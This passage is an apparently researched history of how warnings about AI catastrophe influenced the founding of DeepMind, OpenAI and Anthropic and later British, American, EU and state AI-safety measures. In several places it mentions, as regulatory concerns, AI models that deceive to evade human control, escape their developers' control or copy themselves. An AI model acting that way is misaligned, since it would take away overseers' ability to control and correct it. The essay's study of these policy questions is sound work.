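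Two months later, on 31 October 2009, Legg gave a public warning of his own in a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), written two days later by a member of the audience, describes his last slide. In it, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would manage a million billion calculations a second, and that researchers would have worked out how a certain kind of neural network learns and how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be building AGI modelled on the brain. Some would get time on supercomputers a thousand times more powerful than their own machines, and superintelligence might suddenly appear there, with unpredictable results. Legg expected that nobody would have a practical theory of how to make it safe by then.

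Wood could think of only two responses. Researchers could switch from building AGI to making it friendly, which looked very hard to arrange because they work independently all over the world. Or people could look for reasons to think AGI would take longer, which he considered reckless. Legg responded by co-founding a company to build AGI.

Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), describes Hassabis and Legg bonding over a lecture that Legg gave in 2009 on the dangers of superintelligence. They had met that year as researchers at University College London. The lecture may have been the Halloween talk, though Legg may well have lectured on the subject more than once. Sources from 2009 document his public warnings, but the claim that the warning drew Hassabis to him is a later recollection, and it flatters a company that wants people to trust it with the technology.

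Hassabis had other reasons to build AI. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's book, he sees himself as a pure scientist and wants to surpass Newton and Einstein in understanding reality. He also identifies with Ender Wiggin, a science-fiction hero whose choices decide humanity's conflict with another intelligent species. DeepMind's stated mission was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve humanity's problems, and someone could have that goal without having read any warnings about AI.

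Still, Hassabis had a view about safety from early on. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis never belonged to the crowd around the Singularity Institute but shared its assumption that a "singleton", a single project with no competitors, offered the best chance of safe AI. He imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre, like the one at Los Alamos. Hassabis hoped to run such a project even though another DeepMind founder had argued in print against relying on a single one. The singleton idea matters for what happened later because anyone who holds it will regard a second serious lab as a disaster in itself.

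#### The first money

MIRI, the institute that issued the warnings, also helped DeepMind find an investor. Yudkowsky and Soares write that they introduced Hassabis and Legg to their first major funder at a conference MIRI organised, and that they look back on this with "ambivalence or regret". Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), identifies the funder as Peter Thiel, who had also given money to MIRI. These are later recollections, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no obvious reason to invent a story that embarrasses them, and Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a similar account.

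There is much less evidence that Thiel invested because of a warning. *Book review* attributes his interest in 2010 partly to how contrarian building AGI looked at the time. By late 2012 he had stopped putting more money into DeepMind because it had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. An investor worried mainly about catastrophe would be unlikely to stop for the second reason. The institute had brought together people who took AGI seriously when few others did, and some of them wanted to build it. This was an ordinary attention hazard, since a conference about the danger also gave them a place to meet investors.

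Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind had a clearer connection to a warning, though the warning came from DeepMind's own chief executive, Demis Hassabis. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) retells the story. When Musk talked about settling Mars, Hassabis replied that a sufficiently advanced AI could follow people there and destroy the colony too. Musk said nothing for a full minute. He then invested $5 million in DeepMind to keep an eye on the technology. The story is a recollection that seems polished by retelling, but if it is accurate, a warning of catastrophe persuaded Musk to fund the research he feared.

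*Book review* suggests that Musk may have prompted Google to buy DeepMind by bragging about his stake to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. When Musk learned of Google's interest in late 2013, he and the investor Luke Nosek hurried to make a rival offer. They spent an hour on a video call with Hassabis, and Musk told him that the future of AI "should not be controlled by Larry". Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for roughly $500 million.

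Hassabis chose Google largely because it could credibly promise enough computing power and would free him from fundraising. Facebook had offered more money, but he turned it down because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not seem to consider AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Hassabis thus preferred a buyer who accepted the claim that AI would be powerful. Page also promised him a safety council with Musk as a member. Suleyman had pressed for such oversight harder than DeepMind's other leaders, but the council met only once.

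### OpenAI

Before starting OpenAI, Musk and Altman both warned the public about AI and supported efforts to reduce the danger. In August 2014 Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. The following January he pledged $10 million for AI safety research. Altman, then head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He also recommended Bostrom's book, and in a second post he called on governments to regulate the technology.

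On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He asked what Musk thought of a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would be paid like start-up employees if they succeeded. The lab would also "aggressively" support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation. The exchange became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it.

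Altman's email ties a warning to the founding of a lab more directly than any other document. He starts out wanting to stop AI, gives up on that in a sentence, and ends with a plan to build it. He thinks AI "almost definitely" can't be stopped, and that may well be certain enough to justify his plan. But in the email he doesn't discuss how Google would react to a new competitor or explain why Google would be worse than anyone else.

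On 24 June, Altman emailed a more detailed plan. The lab's mission would be to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", because spreading power among many people seemed safest to him. He wrote that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He proposed starting with seven to ten people. He, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use the technology when it wasn't obvious what was good for the world.

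In the same email, Altman suggested delaying a letter on regulation that he had been preparing until the lab was running. He could then release it with a message that, since they were now doing this, he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. He offered to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

The delay has a charitable explanation. Altman suspected that more people would support the letter once it was out, and officials might listen more closely to somebody who was building the technology than to a blogger. But the order also suited the new company, which would be in place before anybody discussed rules for it. The email is compatible with both explanations, but it does show that Altman, who was planning both the lab and the letter, put the lab first.

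#### The meeting at SpaceX

In August 2015 DeepMind's safety council held its only meeting, at the headquarters of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. DeepMind described its plans to a group that included Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Both men backed OpenAI when it was founded that December. *Book review* quotes Mallaby's account that Hassabis was furious because he had invited them in good faith and they had used what they heard to double-cross him.

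According to the emails, Musk had agreed to Altman's plan in June, well before the meeting, so nothing DeepMind disclosed there can have given him the idea. His presence looks worse as a result, since he was already helping to plan a rival. The failure of the safety council also cannot have caused the founding of OpenAI, though people usually recount the two events in an order that suggests it did. What Musk heard might have made him hurry or spend more, but no email from that autumn confirms this.

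The meeting ended Hassabis's hope for a single careful project. It was meant to be a check on the leading lab, but it included a future competitor. When a company shows its plans to worried outsiders so they can judge the danger, it also informs any of them who would rather build the technology themselves. The race models do not account for disclosure to someone who is still deciding whether to enter.

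#### What the founders feared

Few of the emails from OpenAI's first months discuss how a superintelligence might escape control. Most are about people, money and DeepMind.

| Date | Writer | What the email proposes or fears |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2015 | Altman | Bylaws under which the board must consent before anyone releases technology that could endanger humanity |
| 22 November 2015 | Musk | Announcing $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook |
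| 8 December 2015 | Musk | A public announcement whose whole purpose is to attract the best researchers |
| 11 December 2015 | Altman | Raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year before DeepMind makes counteroffers |
| 19 February 2016 | Musk | A better than 10 percent chance that DeepMind creates a "deep mind" within two or three years |
| 22 February 2016 | Musk | Losing to DeepMind, with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" |
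| 27 April 2016 | Musk | Any single company or person controlling AI |

The bylaw of 20 November is a real safety measure, and Altman proposed it before the lab had a name. The other evidence shows a fear that the wrong people will own the technology. In the email of 22 February, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In April, after Zuckerberg had called his fears "hysterical", Musk told an aide that such a powerful technology calls for caution and for spreading its power widely, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI." As late as September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman, two of the lab's other founders, told Musk that the goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", whether under Hassabis or under Musk himself.

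So the founders took the claim that AI will bring great power at least as seriously as the claim that people may lose control of it. Fear of Google's power gave them an obvious reason to start a competitor and give its results away.

A quarrel with Page may have strengthened Musk's fear. Late one night at a party, Page called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Musk reacted strongly. This grievance at least concerned the danger itself, since Page seemed not to mind the outcome that Musk dreaded. Mallaby offers a less generous explanation. He writes that Musk was still bitter in 2015 that DeepMind had rejected his bid, and that he wanted nobody to build AI if he could not. Either motive would explain Musk's emails about DeepMind, and he may have had both.

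The estimate in Musk's email of 19 February also shows how a forecast can set the pace of work. He argued that it is far better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them, and asked for a significant result within six to nine months and a "high sense of urgency". Sutskever, who ran the research, replied the same morning that they could not build AI yet because they lacked key ideas. He thought they could get a respectable result in that time, but that one big enough to change the field would take longer. Deliberately overestimating a rival might be prudent for one company, but in a race the rival sees the faster pace and has to respond to it, which makes the policy resemble the US Air Force's mistake about Soviet missiles.

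#### A warning about OpenAI itself

On 2 January 2016, less than a month after OpenAI's launch, Musk received a warning about the lab. The sender, whose name is redacted in the court documents, wrote that publishing AI research openly would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk to the world. The sender linked to a blog post on the subject and asked for counter-arguments.

Musk forwarded the argument to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied within the hour and accepted much of it. He wrote that if AI improves very suddenly, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build unsafe AI. He thought OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to its goal. The "open" in its name, he wrote, meant that everyone should share the benefits, though sharing the science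 was still the right strategy in the short and perhaps medium term, at least for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup" to Sutskever.

The exchange is a small but unusually clear example of a warning changing what a lab intended to do. Within five minutes of Sutskever's reply, the founders had agreed in principle to hold back dangerous research. But nobody in the thread addressed the warning's wider challenge to the approach that was supposed to make OpenAI safer than Google. The founders kept publishing for the time being, partly to help with hiring. It is also hard to tell whether a lab keeps research secret for safety or to protect its lead.

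#### Money, control and the trial

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised how much computing power they would need. OpenAI (2024) published a second set of emails in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to answer Musk's lawsuit, so the selection favours the company. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion in hardware. His requirements for being "in the business of building safe AGI" were all about getting ahead: OpenAI had to have the best results every year, grow from 600 to 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible, and secure an overwhelming advantage in hardware.

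That month Musk forwarded a newspaper article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and outlined a path from nonprofit to for-profit company to government project. Two years earlier, the rival in these arguments had been Google. *Book review* treats China in such arguments as a rationalisation for competition that people want for other reasons. The July email gives this view some support, since Musk was already discussing a new structure when he brought up China, but China had also just announced its plan.

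The talks then broke down over who would be in charge. OpenAI states that Musk demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive, and that the others refused because this would give one person control of the technology. Fear of that outcome had also helped to start the lab. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. His demand does not show that his earlier fear was insincere, since he could have believed that he was the safe person to hold such power. In the earlier arithmetic, this belief leads overconfident founders to enter the field.

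The 2026 trial of Musk's suit revealed another document on motives, an email that Altman sent to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, seven years after the company's founding (quoted in Willison, 2026). Altman wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor such as Stability did. He wrote that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funded.

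Someone worried about a crowded race could defend the plan, but an ordinary company would want the same thing to protect its market, and the quoted passage gives no safety reason. The passage is poor evidence about Altman's motives in 2015, but it does show that his reasoning had reversed. He once argued that the world needed another lab, and by 2022 he was looking for ways to keep new ones from getting started.

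#### How much Altman owed to Yudkowsky

Altman, a founder of OpenAI, posted on Twitter on 3 February 2023 that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to speed up AGI than anyone else. He wrote that Yudkowsky had got Altman and many others interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when hardly anyone would discuss the idea, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Taken literally, the post means that the most prominent person warning about AI risk helped bring about two frontier labs.

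There are reasons to discount Altman's claim about OpenAI. He was recalling a decision made more than seven years earlier, and he was in an argument. Two months before his post, Yudkowsky had publicly blamed the people building AI for humanity's coming doom, and the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) took the post as a retort. The claim would work as a retort whether or not it was accurate. Yudkowsky has no role in the decision in the 2015 emails made public so far. What he and Soares later wrote matches Altman's claim about DeepMind's funding, but they repeat his claim about OpenAI without confirming it.

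Being "interested in AGI" is also weaker than being afraid of it, and Altman may have taken from Yudkowsky mainly the idea that the technology was possible and important. In *Reflections*, a blog post of January 2025, Altman wrote that the founders started OpenAI because they believed AGI was possible and could be the most impactful technology in human history. They wanted to work out how to build it and make it broadly beneficial, and they were excited to try to "make our mark on history". The passage does not mention catastrophe. Altman was by then running a large company with products to sell, which may explain the optimistic emphasis, but he had earlier proposed a Manhattan Project, so the ambition is easy to believe.

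### Anthropic

Anthropic's founders already knew about the warnings before they started the company. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, commented on the drafts of Altman's blog posts in 2015, and Altman thanked him by name. In 2016, while at Google, Amodei and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents that badly designed AI systems could cause. He then joined OpenAI, where he led work on safety and later most of the research.

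Amodei's work at OpenAI shows how safety research prompted by warnings can also lead to more capable AI. According to the journalist Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), he oversaw a project from 2017 to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. He wanted a language model good enough to hold a meaningful conversation about human values, and OpenAI's first one, GPT-1, was too limited. So he and other safety researchers helped to train larger ones, up to GPT-2, which was one of the largest language models of its day, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets).

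OpenAI had warned that GPT-2 might be dangerous. Larger models could be worse, and some of Amodei's colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. According to Hao, Amodei instead wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the resulting model, to give the company time to work on safety before others caught up. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand of the best chips available, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. The result was GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters.

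This was the argument for a healthy lead that Aschenbrenner would make about countries four years later. But the knowledge behind the lead did not stay private. In January 2020, Amodei and several others who would soon found Anthropic published a paper on scaling laws, formulas for how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. That June, OpenAI offered GPT-3 to outside developers. Hao reports that researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook then pressed their managers for the resources to build similar models. Most executives held back until ChatGPT was released.

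#### The departure

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Amodei was leaving and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project, which would probably focus less on product development and more on research. The announcement did not mention catastrophe. It is one of the few documents about Anthropic's origin from the time, and both sides had reason to keep it polite, since Amodei left after a bitter dispute with OpenAI's leaders. No lawsuit has made the Anthropic founders' emails from those months public, as Musk's lawsuit did with those of OpenAI's founders, so almost everything else known about the founding comes from what the founders chose to tell people later.

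Amodei has explained the decision to leave OpenAI in more than one way. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, he described a group inside the company that had come to believe, while making GPT-2 and GPT-3, that models would keep improving with more computing power, with almost no end in sight, and that they needed safety work as well. He said the founders trusted each other to act on both beliefs and left to do so. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he put more weight on trust and vision, saying it was unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision and better to carry out your own with people you trust. He denied that the group had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft or because its members objected to selling products.

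These accounts are compatible, and together they suggest that the danger was only part of the reason. People who only wanted to stop OpenAI from going too fast could have campaigned against it, joined a university or advised a government. Amodei's group believed in both the danger and scaling, and only a company of their own would let them act on both beliefs without having to persuade somebody else. Their own warning may have mattered most, since the scaling results gave them a reason to expect dangerous systems fairly soon. That is an inference from the two beliefs Amodei described.

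#### The published case

Anthropic set out its reasoning in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023). It expected AI to have an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution, perhaps within a decade. It warned that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful systems to behave reliably, and that competition might lead companies or countries to deploy systems they could not trust. Some dangers might appear only in very capable models, so safety researchers would need to study such models. Anthropic gave this as a major reason for its existence, because the research required an institution that could work with the largest models and still put safety first.

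In January 2026, Anthropic called its position a "calculated bet" in the constitution for its Claude models, a public statement of how they should behave. It argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. Altman had made much the same argument to Musk in 2015, with Google as the careless developer. By the time Anthropic's founders adopted the argument, they counted OpenAI, the lab Altman had proposed, among the competitors they thought they could improve on.

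Anthropic makes a fuller case than Altman did in his email. It argues that safety research itself needs a frontier lab, and it has also said that it hopes to push rivals towards better practices by example. The founders had evidence that safety research needs a frontier lab, having spent years doing such research on models they had built. They had less evidence for the assumption that powerful AI was coming regardless, because they had done much to show that scaling worked and so had helped to speed up the progress they were observing.

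Investors who feared a catastrophe supplied much of the first money. Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, led the $124 million round that Anthropic announced in May 2021. Moskovitz, whom Altman had wanted on OpenAI's governing board in 2015, also took part. The names and the sum were documented at the time, but the investors' reasons are partly inferred from their earlier support for research on AI risk. Their investments are still stronger evidence of the warnings' influence than Thiel's investment in DeepMind, because both men had funded such research for years and would have had easier ways to make money in 2021.

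Commercial motives appear in Anthropic's documents soon afterwards. In 2023, TechCrunch reported on an investor presentation in which the company predicted that whoever trained the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. A founder worried about catastrophe might believe this and want a careful company in front. The prediction is also an ordinary sales pitch, and it spreads the claim about decisive advantage to investors who care mainly about their return.

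Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022. *Core Views on AI Safety* explains that the company used it for safety research instead of releasing it publicly. That autumn, OpenAI heard a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT in response, which ended a period when the labs had been fairly cautious about releasing models. Hassabis told Mallaby five months later that "this is wartime."

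## Which warnings led to safety institutes and AI laws?

ChatGPT's release also makes it harder to tell whether governments were responding to warnings of catastrophe, because the best-known public warnings followed within six months of it. Ministers heard about extinction in the same spring that they heard about cheating students, fake photographs and lost jobs. They may also quote a warning to justify something they had already decided to do. Checking what a government was doing before a warning came out, and what its measure covers, helps show whether the warning influenced it. A test of whether a model can escape human control is stronger evidence that anyone feared a superintelligence than a rule on watermarks is, because deepfakes and plagiarism gave officials no reason to order such a test.

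### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. GPT-4 had been released eight days earlier. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. It combined several fears, from propaganda and unemployment to nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It also made milder requests, including new regulators, outside audits, watermarks on AI-generated content and tracking of large stocks of computing power.

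Musk signed the letter early, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI. The list has since grown to 31,810 names. Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI start-ups, also signed, and described the row that followed in a Financial Times essay, reprinted by Today in the Markets as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Some signatures were fake, and some researchers whose work the letter cited said they disagreed with it. A research institute founded by Timnit Gebru, a critic of the big AI companies, dismissed the danger of godlike AI as "hype" that companies use to attract attention and capital. No lab paused its work, and no government ordered a pause.

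The other warning was a single sentence stating that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 30 May 2023). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it, as did Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis of Google DeepMind. More than 350 people had signed by the first day, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

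The statement did not call for any particular action. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the group wanted to establish a consensus about the danger, whereas the pause letter called for a specific policy on a clear schedule. This made the statement much easier for politicians to use, because quoting it committed them to very little. A British prime minister and a president of the European Commission quoted it in major speeches within five months. European lawmakers who cited the pause letter added that they disagreed with its "more alarmist statements".

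### The United Kingdom

In spring 2023 the British government was focused mainly on growth. At the end of March it published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators. In April it committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce; foundation models are the general-purpose systems that power products such as ChatGPT. Carter's *Chair of UK Gov's Foundation Model Taskforce Announced* reports that the money was meant to build "sovereign capabilities" in these models as well as to guide safety work. The government therefore set aside the money before the extinction statement, and partly for commercial reasons, though it later paid for the safety institute.

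Hogarth's essay appeared the same month. He described asking a prominent AI researcher at a London dinner in February how far away AGI was. The researcher replied, "It's possible from now onwards." Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and wrote that he was part of the community he was criticising. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) highlighted his warning that godlike AI could bring "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". As a thought experiment, he proposed an "Island", a highly secure facility where it would be legal to try to build godlike AI, and nowhere else. No system could leave until its makers had proved it safe. He also believed that many leaders in the field would privately welcome government intervention.

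On 18 June the government made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. He had to agree to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, praised his business experience and the annual AI report he had co-written since 2018, but didn't mention his essay or extinction. Ministers probably knew about the essay because it was prominent and they were hiring the man who wrote it, but his report and contacts would have made him a plausible candidate without it.

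Between the essay and the appointment, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had started talking about extinction. On 24 May he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) called AI the defining technology of the age. In a joint statement quoted by The Independent, Sunak and the company heads listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation to "existential threats". When the extinction statement came out six days later, Sunak shared it on Twitter and said the government was "looking very carefully" at it, as STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reported.

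TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a more dramatic account, citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, in which Sunak surprised his guests by asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But that declaration was not yet public on 24 May. Sunak may have seen it early, or the two people may have merged separate conversations. Either way, existential risk was on the agenda in Downing Street before the declaration was published, so its publication cannot have put the subject there.

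*Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given on 26 October, is better evidence. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in full and called the danger unlikely and disputed. He then said that leaders have a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warn of such risks, and announced the world's first AI Safety Institute. No other government has documented so plainly how a warning led to an institution. The source of the warning seems to have mattered a great deal, since Sunak's stated reason for acting was that the developers themselves were worried.

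The warning explains what the institute was for better than it explains why it was set up. A team and a budget already existed, and Sunak had other reasons to expand them. He promised that leadership in safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and in the same speech he set aside a further £100 million to speed up the use of AI in areas such as medicine. He also said he would not rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. Sunak took the warning seriously and decided to have officials test AI models while companies remained free to build them.

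The following week Britain hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the EU agreed a declaration that AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", as the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported. The AI Safety Institute opened on 2 November with Hogarth as its chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed its subjects, from bias and misinformation to the "unlikely but extreme" possibility that humanity loses control of AI completely. ChatGPT made some kind of British response likely, but loss of control was on the list because of the people who had been warning about it.

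### The United States

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Under the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry, developers of the leading models would have to share their safety test results with the government. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry to quickly*, also reported plans for safety standards, guidance on watermarks, and provisions on privacy, civil rights and workers.

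Biden's staff gave many reasons for the order. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who led the work, recalled that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had learned that software can clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media. Unions and civil rights groups pressed the White House to address harms that AI was already causing, such as mistaken arrests after faulty facial recognition. At Camp David, Reed and Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Nobody offered the film as a forecast, so it doesn't count as a risk warning, but Reed thought it gave Biden "plenty more to worry about".

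People with stronger views about AI's dangers also had access to the White House. Reed invited Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and his colleagues there in spring 2023, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*. Good Morning America's *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order* reported that Barack Obama talked to AI executives, researchers and campaigners and passed on what he learned.

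Lobbying is another possible cause. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) drew on government records about Jason Matheny, a senior technology adviser to Biden until June 2022. He had brought in staff who later pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and these staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some critics consider these ties a conflict of interest. But warnings could still have had an influence, because money from investors who fear a catastrophe may be one way a warning reaches a government. Matheny also left before ChatGPT was released and 16 months before Biden signed the order.

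The order's text reflects this mixture. It opens by listing fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and threats to national security. But the reporting duty covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. The order also defined the models at issue to include those that could evade human control through deception, so its drafters were worried about more than deepfakes. The link to warnings of catastrophe is therefore fairly strong for the reporting duty and weak for most of the rest, which Biden would probably have ordered anyway.

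The US AI Safety Institute followed within days. IET's *UK and US launch AI safety institutes* reported that both governments announced their institutes during the Bletchley summit. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, spoke of AI's "profound risk" but did not mention extinction. The timing suggests that the summit gave the US government a deadline, and perhaps a reason to compete with Britain for leadership on AI safety. If so, the extinction statement influenced the US institute partly through its effect on Britain. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration later renamed the institute.

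### The European Union

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, so the warnings of 2023 cannot have caused it. The draft classified AI by use, with strict rules for high-risk purposes such as screening job applicants, and contained little about general-purpose models. National governments added some provisions on these models in December 2022, only days after ChatGPT's release and too soon to have drafted them in response.

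The warnings may have influenced EU lawmakers. On 17 April 2023, in *A call to action on very powerful AI*, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the Act agreed with the pause letter's core message that AI needed serious political attention. They promised to add rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" and asked Commission president von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a world summit on AI.

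Yet the lawmakers gave their main reason before they mentioned the letter. They wrote that powerful AI had suddenly become available to the public, and that this had made them "pause and reflect" on their work. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*, the Act had by then been in draft for nearly two years. Fox News reported that a committee had postponed a key vote on it after a meeting about the disruption ChatGPT was causing. The Act regulated AI according to its use, which left a gap once millions of people were using one chatbot for all kinds of tasks. The lawmakers would have had to fill that gap even without the letter's warning about losing control of civilisation.

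In September, von der Leyen (2023) read out the extinction statement in full in her annual address to Parliament, *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, and urged lawmakers to adopt the Act as soon as possible. She also proposed a global panel of experts on AI, modelled on the one for climate change, an idea that Sunak took up six weeks later. Her Commission had written the Act before the statement appeared, so her use of the statement is better evidence that it was useful than that it led to the law.

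That autumn France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own young AI companies. In December the negotiators agreed on two levels of obligation. All developers of general-purpose models must publish some information about them. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

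Recital 110 of the final Act, which explains what systemic risks include, gives a better clue to the warnings' influence than von der Leyen's speech does. It mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", words that also appear in the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed about five weeks before the negotiators reached their deal. The recital also mentions models that copy themselves or train other models. The Act has rules for general-purpose models because of ChatGPT, but these dangers came from the literature on loss of control. Without the warnings, the Act would probably have had a similar chapter with a different list of risks.

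### American states

California's SB 1047, the state bill with the closest ties to the extinction statement, never became law. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and it aimed to prevent disasters such as mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks costing $500 million or more. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored the bill. Hinton and Bengio both supported it.

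Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, though he accepted the warning in his veto message, writing that California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Another plausible explanation for the veto is lobbying by the industry, which is very important to California's economy.

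A year later to the day, he signed a milder bill by the same senator, SB 53. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That is far short of extinction, but the law counts only certain kinds of incident, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must say how they assess such risks, but the law lets them decide how much risk is acceptable.

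New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe their terms.

| Bill | Main requirements for developers of the largest models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Take reasonable care to prevent mass-casualty disasters, be able to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, report incidents within 72 hours | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
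| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits begin in 2028 |

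The laws that passed require much less than SB 1047 would have. Several frontier labs were already publishing safety frameworks when Newsom signed SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed the bill. A company that already does what a law requires loses little by supporting it and gains if its rivals have to do the same. So warnings of catastrophe explain well why these laws have a subject so unusual for state legislation, while the companies' interests help explain why they mainly require disclosure. The warnings explain the New York and Illinois laws less well than California's, because once one large state had a workable text, others could adapt it without giving much thought to superintelligence. Illinois did make a substantive addition by requiring audits, which no other state does.

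### A federal ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

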